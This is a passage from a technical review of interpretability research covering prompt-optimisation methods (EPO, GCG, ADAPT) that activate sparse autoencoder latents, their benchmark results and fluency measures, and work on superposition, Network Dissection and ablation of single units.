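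The lower limit, meant to exclude repetition, may also have excluded much of the most natural text in the comparison. One competing method was to ask GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, for text that would activate the latent. Only 261 of its 612 outputs fell within the range. GPT-4o writes fluently, so most of the others were probably too predictable rather than too strange.

### Replacing many tokens at once

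EPO can get stuck on prompts that no single replacement can improve, so Graham and colleagues introduced two variants that occasionally rewrite larger parts of a prompt.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts and their activations. GPT-4o looks for patterns in the prompts with the strongest activations and writes new candidates, including grammatical paraphrases. EPO then continues from these candidates. GPT-4o receives no description of the latent and no corpus examples.

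EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion model for text. An ordinary language model predicts the next token from those before it, whereas LLaDA fills gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the program does the following:

1. Record the latent's activation on each token of the prompt.
2. Freeze the 25% of tokens with the highest activations.
3. Freeze each of the remaining tokens with a probability of 25%.
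4. Have LLaDA replace all the other tokens.
5. Return the new text to EPO for further optimisation.

In a prompt of 36 tokens, this freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, and LLaDA rewrites the other 20.

One weakness is that a latent may be active on one token because of another. Shabalin and colleagues studied a latent for antonyms that was active on "and" in "left and right". Freezing "and" but replacing "left" could remove the cause of the activation. The randomly frozen tokens give some protection, and later rounds of EPO can restore the activation, but the method seems better suited to latents that respond to the active token itself.

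Neither variant adds much computing time. One round of EPO took about 1.05 seconds on the researchers' GPU, so 150 rounds took a little over two and a half minutes. Each call to LLaDA added about half a second, and each call to GPT-4o about seven seconds.

### EPO against corpus examples and GPT-4o

The table shows how often each method produced a higher activation than three of its competitors, counting only text within the fluency range. When used alone, but not in EPO-Assist, GPT-4o received a published description of the latent and its top corpus examples. GCG, which has no fluency penalty, is a second comparison.

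| Method | Beats EPO | Beats GPT-4o | Beats corpus examples | Average relative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 97.3% | 95.1% | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 98.7% | 94.9% | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 3.79 |
| GCG | 6.3% | 82.1% | 68.8% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | – | 17.3% | 0.45 |
| Corpus examples | 4.1% | 81.3% | – | 0.85 |

According to the appendix, these figures cover only the 102 Gemma latents. They leave little doubt that EPO can find texts that activate latents more strongly than the published examples, of which there were about ten per latent. The comparison with GPT-4o covers only about 75 latents, because none of GPT-4o's texts for the rest fell within the range. GPT-4o also could not measure how well its attempts worked, while EPO tested thousands of candidates.

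The two variants improve on EPO less clearly. The 95% interval for the win rate over EPO is 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting and 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist.

The averages in the last column are less reliable than the win rates. Each score is an activation divided by the corpus maximum, so a corpus example should not score above 1, yet one reached 35.38. Some scores were negative, although an SAE latent's activation can't fall below zero. The activations and the corpus maxima may come from slightly different measurements. Such a mismatch would matter less for the win rates, because they compare methods on the same latent, and dividing both activations by the same positive number does not change which is larger.

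Vocabulary diversity affected the results most. EPO and its variants did better on latents with a more diverse vocabulary, while corpus examples and GPT-4o did not. A plausible reason is that the search can combine a latent's many triggers in ways that ordinary text rarely does, but has little left to find for a one-word latent once it has found the word.

The ranking also depends on scoring each prompt by its highest activation at any token. When the researchers optimised and scored the average activation over the whole prompt instead, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting beat the corpus examples on only 50.0%. They consider the maximum a better target, partly because the published examples are chosen by their maximum activation. But for a latent that is active throughout French text, the average seems at least as relevant. Cardoso and colleagues measured the activation at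 a prompt's last token, without filtering by fluency, and also found that GCG beat EPO on most latents.

### A latent that responds to "1"

In one case, EPO revealed that a latent's description on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes examples and automatically written labels for SAE latents, was misleading. GPT-4o relied on this information and failed to activate the latent precisely. The EPO-based methods, which did not use the description, found specific inputs that activated the latent strongly, and Graham and colleagues concluded that it fires mostly on the number "1".

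For another latent, the top corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the EPO-based methods found stronger activations with famous people from the past. A corpus with few historical texts could easily give the wrong impression, as the Quora questions did for BERT's neuron 221.

These are selected examples, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often such prompts lead to a better description. Strong activations from "1" and from historical figures show that the original descriptions were incomplete. Finding out which description covers more of a latent's ordinary activity would require testing both on texts from its whole activation range.

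### Shortcuts in the story tasks

The story tasks test whether a method can write a sentence that fits its surroundings. The researchers wrote 100 short stories, each with one editable sentence. The surrounding text leads a language model to predict a particular word, and the task is to make another word more likely by changing only the editable sentence. Each story has five alternative target words, giving 500 tasks, but the main evaluation uses only the first target word.

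In one story, a hiker checks the weather forecast and packs extra water, so the model predicts that he will reach the summit "triumphant". EPO raised the probability of "injured" by having him choose unsuitable gear instead. The researchers wanted edits like this because the sentence makes sense and explains the new prediction.

In another story, economists judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the task is to replace "sound" with "rash". EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the sentence promotes "rash" in its medical sense. This reveals an association in the model but doesn't show what would make a policy seem hasty.

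A cruder and more common shortcut was to put the target word itself into the sentence. In a random sample of 20 stories, the researchers found that EPO did this in eight and EPO-Assist in two. Graham and colleagues suggest filtering out such prompts, as Thompson and colleagues did in their "dog" experiment.

GPT-4o did best when it was given the target word, changing the model's preference more than EPO did in 87.5% of comparisons. EPO-Assist beat EPO in 68.8%, even though it used GPT-4o without giving it the target word. For stories, a capable language model with a clear instruction had an advantage over a search that used the model's gradients. In the benchmark's remaining tasks, attempts to recover hidden triggers from a model's outputs mostly failed.

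### Does low cross-entropy mean natural text?

To check whether cross-entropy measures fluency, Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate 80 sentences from the story tasks, 20 from each of four methods, from 0 to 5. The raters agreed closely with each other. The rank correlation between their average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings.

This correlation is less conclusive than it sounds, because the methods differ greatly in fluency. Suppose human ratings and cross-entropy gave the same order for the four methods, with no overlap between methods, but random orders for the 20 sentences within each method. The expected correlation across all 80 sentences would still be 0.94. The real methods overlap, so the ratings and cross-entropy must have agreed on more than the order of the methods. But the overall correlation alone cannot show that cross-entropy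 identifies the more natural of two similar EPO prompts, which is what the search uses it for. A correlation calculated within each method would show this.

Repetition is the best-known case in which low perplexity does not indicate good text. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that repeated passages lower the perplexity computed by pretrained language models (PLMs) without improving the text, and that punctuation can change it considerably. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the same problem in text from models whose internal activations researchers had altered. Perplexity did not match the coherence of the text, probably because a model assigns high probability to a token that has just appeared 20 times in a row.

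The lower limit of 3 excludes prompts that are pure repetition, but not prompts that mix repetition with gibberish. If half the tokens in a prompt are gibberish with an average cross-entropy of 9.5 and the other half are repetition with an average of 0.5, the whole prompt averages 5.0, which is within the range even though neither half reads naturally.

Another option is to measure repetition separately. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes this score for written explanations of a model's predictions:

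FDR = (Dist₂)² / ln(perplexity)

The Fluency-Diversity Rate (FDR) is Dist₂² divided by the mean cross-entropy, where Dist₂ is the share of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct. A text with no repeated pairs and a cross-entropy of 4 scores 1/4 = 0.25. A text of one word repeated 12 times has 11 pairs but only one distinct pair, so it scores (1/11)² ≈ 0.008 even with a cross-entropy of 1.

Such a score would suit many latents but could hide what others respond to. Shabalin and colleagues examined a Gemma latent that responds to the word "quite", and some of its strongest prompts just repeated "quite" many times, which made them hard to read and added little information. They also examined a Gemma latent that responds to repeated tokens, where penalising repetition would steer the search away from the right answer because repetition is the feature.

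Cross-entropy also depends on the model that calculates it. Shabalin and colleagues found that Gemma gave high probabilities to odd fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the start of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured prompts that began with them. They solved this by placing the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt. Graham and colleagues add that cross-entropy favours generic sentences.

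The choice of cross-entropy limit can change which method seems better. In the story tasks, the researchers compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant in EPO-Assist. GPT-4o changed the target model's preference between the two words more on average (2.18 against 1.71), but its sentences had a higher mean cross-entropy (8.46 against 5.38). When only sentences with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 were counted, GPT-4o-mini did better 60% of the time, because more of its sentences fell in that range.

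## Does a fluency penalty make prompts easier to interpret? The ADAPT test

Thompson and colleagues designed EPO around the idea that a fluent prompt explains a feature better than gibberish does, and its variants are based on the same assumption. Shabalin and colleagues likewise considered GCG's strings of random tokens less useful for understanding what a network responds to. *ContextBench* did not test this idea, because its human raters judged how natural the sentences were, not what they revealed about a latent.

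Cardoso and colleagues tested directly whether a fluency penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. They point out that people who attack chatbots need fluent prompts to get past filters that block high-perplexity text, but a search for prompts that activate one latent faces no such filter. They see two other ways the penalty might help: it could keep the search from getting stuck on weak prompts, or it could make the final prompts easier to interpret.

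### How ADAPT works

The test came with a new algorithm, ADAPT, which looks for prompts of about ten tokens and measures the latent's activation at the last one. It begins with a beam search, which grows many short texts in parallel and keeps the best at each step. A run goes as follows:

1. Start three separate groups of prompts from single tokens.
2. Extend each prompt in up to 32 ways with tokens that the language model considers likely, and keep the 30 best prompts in each group. Some extensions add a token at the end, and others insert one in the middle. Repeat until the prompts are long enough.
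3. Take the ten best prompts from any stage of the beam search, and keep the groups separate.
4. Choose one of two kinds of replacement at random. A gradient swap picks from the 512 tokens with the most promising derivatives, as GCG does. A model swap picks a token that the language model itself predicts at that position.
5. Make 32 changed copies of each prompt, and score each copy by its activation minus a fluency penalty.
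6. Reserve two places for the best prompts in each group. Give the remaining places to the copies that most improve on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many one group can take.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for 25 rounds, then return the prompt with the highest activation.

The insertions in step 2 matter because the search measures activation only at the last token. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", a search that adds tokens only at the end may produce "foo foo foo", even though changing the earlier words would work better. The separate groups prevent copies of one early success from filling every place.

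The score in step 5 is

a − λ_t max(0, H − τ)

where a is the activation, H is the prompt's mean cross-entropy, and τ is a threshold below which there is no penalty. The weight λ_t depends on the round t:

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp[−s(t − t_mid)])

Here λ_max is 3, t_mid is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and s sets how sharply it rises. With t_mid = 15 and s = 0.5, for example, the weight would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search therefore optimises almost only for high activations at first, and fluency starts to count later.

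### Results on 486 latents

The benchmark covers 81 latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, between layer 3 and layer 25. *ContextBench* used hand-picked latents, but Cardoso and colleagues sampled theirs automatically, using numerical measures of the same three properties. Locality, for example, is the highest activation in a text divided by the sum of its token activations. A text with activations of 0, 6, 2 and 0 has a locality of 6/8 = 0.75. The sample is still not typical, because it gives rare combinations of properties as much weight as common ones.

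The main score is a prompt's activation divided by the activation of the best corpus example. Besides GCG and EPO, the comparison includes BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients and only adds tokens at the end. The table shows how often one method reached a higher activation than another on the same latent.

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats EPO | Beats BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 78.6% | 84.0% |
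| GCG | – | 63.2% | 56.4% |
| EPO | 36.8% | – | 49.8% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | 50.2% | – |

Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. They often failed on different latents, which supports the decision to combine them. ADAPT matched or beat every other method in all six layers, and GCG rarely succeeded on a latent where ADAPT failed.

ADAPT also tests more prompts than GCG. With these settings, GCG tests 9,600 changed copies per latent (32 copies of each of six prompts, over 50 rounds). ADAPT's main search tests at least 8,000, and its beam search adds thousands more. But ADAPT needs only about 125 backward passes, compared with 300 for GCG. The researchers give a single figure of about 80 seconds per run, so it is hard to tell how evenly they divided computing time between the methods. They also did not remove ADAPT's parts one at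 a time, so the win rates don't show which part helps most.

### How reliable is the token gradient?

Cardoso and colleagues used 50 latents of varied difficulty to check the gradient estimates that GCG and EPO rely on. For each latent, they took the most and least successful of GCG's six prompts and went back through the versions saved during the run. At each stage they tried 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, and another 64 to which the language model assigned high probability in that position.

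Among the 1,024 tokens, the best-ranked raised the activation barely more often than the worst-ranked. But they produced a disproportionate share of the total increase, so a few of them must have raised it a lot. Many of the replacements the language model suggested also raised the activation, even though the gradient had ranked them near the bottom. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

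The gradient is still useful. The top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000, and a ranking can be poor within that narrow band but informative overall. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the better-ranked ones. This supports using the gradient only to make a shortlist, as GCG and EPO do, and explains why ADAPT benefits from a second source of candidates.

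Wu and colleagues deal with the same weakness by searching only among tokens close to the current one, where the estimates are more precise. That could cause problems in feature visualisation, because a local search might never have found "for", a word that activated one BERT neuron although similar words did not.

### Different results from the same start

Results varied widely between random starting prompts in the 60 EPO runs on Pythia's "example" neuron. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG's results also vary when the starting prompt stays the same.

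They used 50 latents from layers 17, 21 and 25, most of them difficult for GCG. They measured difficulty by dividing the corpus maximum by GCG's average activation over all prompts and rounding the result, so a latent has a difficulty of 4 if GCG averages a quarter of the maximum. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by a language model and one made of random tokens. The median spread in final activation between runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the corpus maximum. For example, if the best corpus example has an activation of 50, the three runs might end at 30, 36 and 40.

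The prompt written by a language model led to higher activations in 62% of comparisons. But the researchers tried only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they were the best and worst starting prompts in the main benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that model-written text is a better starting point in general.

The spread is a good reason to run several searches. If one search had a 30% chance of finding the pattern that a latent responds to, six independent searches would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of finding it at least once.

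### Why GCG beats EPO here but loses in ContextBench

EPO reached higher activations than GCG on 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, but GCG did better on 63.2% in the ADAPT benchmark. The two comparisons differ in several ways.

| | Cardoso and colleagues | *ContextBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Latents from Gemma 2 2B | 486, layers 3 to 25 | 102, layer 15 and above |
| GCG's prompts | Six, optimised separately | Three, optimised separately |
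| EPO's prompts | Six that compete with one another | Three runs with eight competing prompts each |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO | 36 |
| Activation counted | At the last token | Highest at any token |
| Fluency limit | None | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 |

The fluency limit can't fully explain EPO's lead over GCG in *ContextBench*. It excluded 182 of GCG's 306 prompts but only 84 of EPO's 838, which made that lead look more decisive. But EPO also had the higher average without the limit, at 3.33 times the corpus maximum compared with GCG's 2.18.

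The number of prompts probably matters more. *ContextBench* ran GCG as a version of EPO with one prompt instead of eight. If each prompt had the same number of changed copies, EPO tested eight times as many copies as GCG. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts. GCG could use all six to look for high activation, while EPO had to spread its six over fluency penalty weights from 0.1 to 15.

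EPO's prompts also compete with each other, so descendants of one successful prompt can replace the rest. For example, the seven "dog" prompts that Thompson and colleagues found all began with "animaux" or "canine". Several similar prompts give less protection against a bad search than several independent ones.

Two other choices in the ADAPT benchmark favoured GCG. The benchmark included early layers, where GCG did well, and stopped EPO after 50 rounds, although Thompson and colleagues had used 300. A fair comparison would give each method the same computing time and number of independent starts, then report activation with and without a fluency limit. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for combining different models, objectives and search methods, could make such a comparison easier to run.

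### Penalties made the search worse

To test whether fluency helps the search, Cardoso and colleagues added a constant penalty to GCG and ran it on the 50 mostly difficult latents. They tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set.

A penalty could in theory have raised the activations by steering the search away from poor local maxima. The result is good evidence that a constant penalty doesn't do this for GCG. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for ADAPT's penalty, which has little effect until late in the run, or for EPO, which doesn't rely on a single weight.

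### Sixty latents and three raters

The second experiment concerned interpretability. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated prompts for 60 latents: the 50 from the penalty experiment and ten more for which the search had beaten the best corpus example. For each latent they saw three prompts in random order, one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the latent's top corpus examples and an explanation that the authors had written. The scale was:

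- 1: no discernible pattern
- 2: roughly the right subject, but otherwise impossible to interpret
- 3: a pattern that makes sense only with the help of the explanation and examples
- 4: a clear pattern that differs from the examples, for instance in language
- 5: an obvious pattern that closely matches the examples

The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations received better ratings (r = 0.645), and those that exceeded the corpus maximum were overwhelmingly easy to interpret, even though plain GCG does not optimise for fluency. ADAPT's prompts received significantly better ratings than those from either version of GCG.

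Interference between overlapping directions may explain why prompts with higher activation tend to be easier to interpret. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, text that scores 20 along the first may add about 6 to the score along the second. A search along the second direction that stops at 6 may therefore have found only text that matches the first. Reaching a much higher score usually requires text that matches the second feature itself.

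The correlation does not prove that raising the activation for a given latent makes its prompts clearer. Some latents respond to a single word, which is easy for the search to find and for a person to recognise. Such latents would produce a correlation even if higher activation did not make prompts clearer. Adding ten latents with unusually high activations may also have strengthened the correlation.

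Raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The significance test for ADAPT's lead probably overstates the certainty. Its test statistic is larger than 60 pairs of scores could produce, so the researchers must have counted several ratings of the same latent as separate evidence.

### Was the penalty strong enough?

A penalty can only improve interpretability if it changes the prompts, and a weight of 1 may have been too low to change them much. Suppose a gibberish prompt has an activation of 60 and a cross-entropy of 10, and a fluent prompt has 50 and 4. With a weight of 1, the gibberish prompt scores higher (60 − 10 = 50, against 50 − 4 = 46). With a weight of 9, the fluent prompt scores higher (50 − 36 = 14, against 60 − 90 = −30). Cardoso and colleagues note that activations tend to be much higher in later layers, and most of the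 rated latents came from those layers. The paper doesn't report how fluent the penalised prompts were, and nobody rated prompts from the runs with weights of 3 or 9.

ADAPT's success doesn't settle the question either, because ADAPT favours fluent text in three places. Its beam search and model swaps both add likely tokens, and its fluency penalty rises to 3 by the end. Its better ratings could come from higher activation, more natural text, or both. A version of ADAPT with λ_max set to zero would have helped to separate these explanations.

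The raters' task also made gibberish easier to interpret. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets can spot "magnetism" among random fragments, when they might not otherwise know which fragment matters. Prompts also score higher on the scale when they agree with the corpus examples, so a prompt that revealed a new trigger could score lower. A stricter test would hide the examples, show each person either fluent or non-fluent prompts with the same activation, and ask them to predict which new texts activate the latent.

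Even with these changes, the result might not apply to single neurons. SAE training favours latents that each respond to one pattern, so the strongest prompt has a good chance of showing that pattern. That was not true of Pythia's neuron L3.N1000.

The experiments show that gibberish can be informative, and that a weak fluency penalty adds little when the search fails to find the right pattern. But a researcher who wants to know whether a latent will be active in ordinary use still has a reason to prefer natural text, regardless of what the raters thought of the alternatives.

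### What people can read in gibberish

Studies of prompts that control a model's output also suggest that gibberish is partly readable. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examined machine-generated prompts for six language models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected what the model wrote next. Experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens afterwards.

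Ignoring the other tokens would be risky, though. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimised prompts to have the same effect as ordinary ones, then replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word. A replacement usually changed the model's output more in an optimised prompt than in a natural one, although the researchers had expected a few meaningful tokens to account for most of the effect. The two findings are compatible because a prompt can have one especially influential token and still depend on the rest. But a reader who recognises "magnetism" may have identified only part of what makes the prompt work.

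Models may also process gibberish differently. In *Unnatural language processing* (2023), researchers asked the language model OPT-1.3b which continent a place belongs to. Putting the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name worked better than "belongs to the continent of". The researchers found differences between natural and machine-generated prompts at every stage of processing, and suggested that models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. Rakotonirina and colleagues are less convinced that machine-generated prompts are special, because some of the changes they made to these prompts had similar effects on ordinary language.

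To check whether a gibberish prompt for a latent needed to be fluent, a researcher can take the pattern that seems to explain the prompt, put it into several ordinary sentences, and see whether the latent is still active. If it is, the search has led to a description that also works on natural text, and the prompt did not need to be fluent.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids searching for prompts by turning a latent's decoder direction directly into a short description. One latent was consistently most active on the word "forever". Its existing label on Neuronpedia was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method produced "forever". Another latent was most active on "lively", and the method produced "lively atmosphere", although the examples also included lively debates. These descriptions need the same check on ordinary sentences, because the decoder direction does not determine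 when a latent is active.

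## One neuron, several features: what single-unit tuning leaves out

Searches such as ADAPT work best when the target responds to one pattern, but some units, like Pythia's neuron L3.N1000, have several unrelated triggers. Elhage and colleagues studied how such units arise in toy networks. They chose the features themselves, so they could compare what a unit seems to respond to with what the network stores.

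### When features share dimensions

The input to a toy network is a list x of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants. Training reduces the loss

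L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

summed over many inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and a single hidden number. The network can store one feature and always output the average for the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which match the inputs exactly. If the features are present at 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong.

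Whether sharing gives a lower loss therefore depends on how often the features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. Dropping one feature gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, while sharing (with b = 0) gives p²/3. If both features are always present, dropping one gives the lower loss (0.083 against 0.333). At p = 0.05, the loss from sharing is about 19 times smaller (0.0008 against 0.0160). The two losses are equal at p = 4/7.

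Elhage and colleagues found the same abrupt switch in trained networks. When features were dense, the networks stored only the most important ones, at right angles to one another. As the features became sparser, the networks first stored extra features in opposite pairs and then in more crowded arrangements, such as pentagons. The final ReLU is essential because it removes small errors. Without it, the same network never gained from storing more features than it had dimensions.

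These results come from very simple networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) note that the 2022 experiments used unlimited fresh data, so they don't show what happens when a network memorises a small training set. A shortage of dimensions is only one possible cause of polysemantic units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units arose from noise or from a penalty that encouraged sparse activity.

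### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time. The five feature directions formed a regular pentagon. The table places the first direction along neuron 1 and gives every direction a length of 1. This rotation is arbitrary, because the hidden layer has no ReLU and a rotated pentagon would work just as well.

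| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score along feature 2's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

Suppose each feature is either fully on or off, and is on in one input out of 1,000. Features 2 and 3 are then on together in only one input out of a million, so a researcher who searches 100,000 inputs to learn what neuron 2 responds to will probably find no such case. The top results will have an activation of 0.95 and share only feature 2, so the researcher will call neuron 2 a detector for feature 2. If each feature were on in 5% of inputs, as in the toy network, one input in 400 would contain both, and a search of a few thousand inputs would find some.

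An unconstrained search turns on both features and reaches 0.95 + 0.59 = 1.54. This shows that feature 3 matters, but in a combination that the network almost never receives. Feature 1 has no effect on neuron 2, so the search leaves it at its starting value.

A natural prior changes the result again. If the penalty R(x) is the negative log-probability of the input, and each feature is independently present 5% of the time, then turning on any feature adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the penalty. With a penalty weight λ, the search includes feature 2 if 0.95 is greater than 2.94λ, and feature 3 if 0.59 is greater than 2.94λ. It therefore returns both features when λ is below 0.20, only feature 2 when λ is between 0.20 and 0.32, and neither when λ is above 0.32.

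The right answer is that either feature excites the neuron, but no value of λ gives that answer. A moderate penalty gives the cleanest result, but only because it leaves out feature 3. Sampling the neuron's whole range of activations would work better here, since inputs that score about 0.59 contain feature 3.

Even a complete tuning curve for neuron 2 would leave out what neuron 1 contributes. An activation of 0.59 in neuron 2 could mean that feature 3 is fully on or that feature 2 is on at 0.62. The rest of the network can tell these cases apart by also using neuron 1, which is at −0.81 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

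### Reading along a feature's own direction

The last column of the table shows the dot product with feature 2's direction, (0.31, 0.95). Feature 2 scores 1.0 and its neighbours score 0.31. A threshold just above 0.31 therefore removes the response to any other feature that occurs alone.

The natural prior now helps. Without a penalty, the search turns on features 1, 2 and 3 and reaches 1.62, so even the correct direction has a misleading maximum. With λ between 0.105 and 0.34, the search returns feature 2 alone, which is correct. The same kind of penalty removed a real response of neuron 2, but here it removes only interference. So whether a natural-looking input describes the target more accurately depends partly on whether the target direction matches one feature.

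The direction still fails for some combinations. If features 1 and 3 are both on and feature 2 is off, the score along feature 2's direction is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The hidden numbers are the same as when feature 2 is on alone at 0.62, so the two cases can't be distinguished from those numbers.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane. A dark red and a medium salmon pink land on the same point. Allowing at most two of the three colours at a time rules out the salmon and removes the ambiguity.

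They then prove how many features can be active at once while still letting the network recover which ones they are. For n features with well-separated directions in d dimensions, the number is on the order of d/log n for random combinations and √d for the worst combination. Ignoring constants, 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions would allow roughly 356 active features in typical cases but only 64 in the worst. Their model treats each feature as either on or off, so these limits apply to detecting features, not to measuring their strength.

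### Random directions and rotated layers

If features lie along their own directions in activation space, single units need not be more meaningful than other directions. Szegedy and colleagues had already reached this conclusion by looking at the images that produced the highest activations, but experiments with random directions in BERT showed that coherent top inputs are weak evidence.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a measurement. They collected images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, and compared each unit with the labels as follows:

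1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds it.
3. For each concept, divide the area shared by the marked regions and the labelled regions by the total area that either covers.
4. Count the unit as a detector for the best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04.

The threshold is low. If the marked and labelled regions each cover 100 pixels, sharing only eight is enough to pass, with a score of 8/192, or 0.042. But other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

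Network Dissection counted the distinct concepts matched by the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then repeated the count after randomly rotating the layer. A rotation replaces the units with 256 new directions at right angles to each other. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network classifies every image exactly as before. Yet the rotated directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

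This is strong evidence that training had aligned some concepts with units in this layer. It doesn't show that every unit has one meaning, because the method keeps only the best label and looks only at the top 0.5% of activations. The method would label neuron 2 in the pentagon a detector for feature 2 if feature 2 were common enough to fill that top range. It also doesn't count concepts that have no label.

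### Deleting selective units

A unit can have a clear preferred input and still matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how much a network's loss increased when they set one unit to zero. They compared this with the unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

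Selective units were no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095 in a small digit classifier and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A 50-layer ImageNet network showed no sign that selective units mattered more. In another experiment, 200 networks with the same design were trained on the same photographs, and the five that did best on new photographs were less affected by deletions than the five that did worst.

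Morcos and colleagues warn that activation maximisation may therefore be misleading. But they acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, which limits the warning considerably. InceptionV1's curve detector, unit 379, has a clear preferred input but probably low class selectivity, because curves appear in many kinds of object. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network, which would make sense if the most useful early units detected simple features that many classes share.

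Average loss can also hide an important unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that deleting one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes. For example, if deleting a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on five of 1,000 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

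The pentagon shows that deleting a neuron can affect features its top inputs don't reveal. Without neuron 2, feature 1 still scores 1.0 along its own direction, and features 3 and 4 score 0.65, but features 2 and 5 both drop to 0.10. Feature 5 depends on neuron 2 as much as feature 2 does, but it never appears among the neuron's top inputs because it lowers the neuron's activation.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two units do the same job, deleting either one may have no effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that when Amjad and colleagues deleted several units together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.

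Leavitt and Morcos raise a more basic objection in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). Deleting units from a network that has already learned to rely on them can't show whether the network needed to learn selective ones. They therefore added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered selectivity. In later work with this method, lowering selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, while raising it made them more robust to adversarial changes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes these results and adds that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the trained network doesn't need them.

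### When efficient coding fixes a neuron's tuning

Some theory now supports the study of single neurons. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) consider networks that have to encode certain information while keeping activity and weights as small as possible. They describe a layer by its similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of its responses to every pair of inputs. Rotating all the responses together changes each neuron's tuning but not the matrix, so the matrix alone doesn't determine which set of tuning curves is most efficient.

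Requiring activations to be non-negative rules out most rotations. Suppose two neurons respond to two inputs with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both responses by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but biological firing rates and the outputs of ReLU units can't be negative. The only change still allowed is swapping the two neurons.

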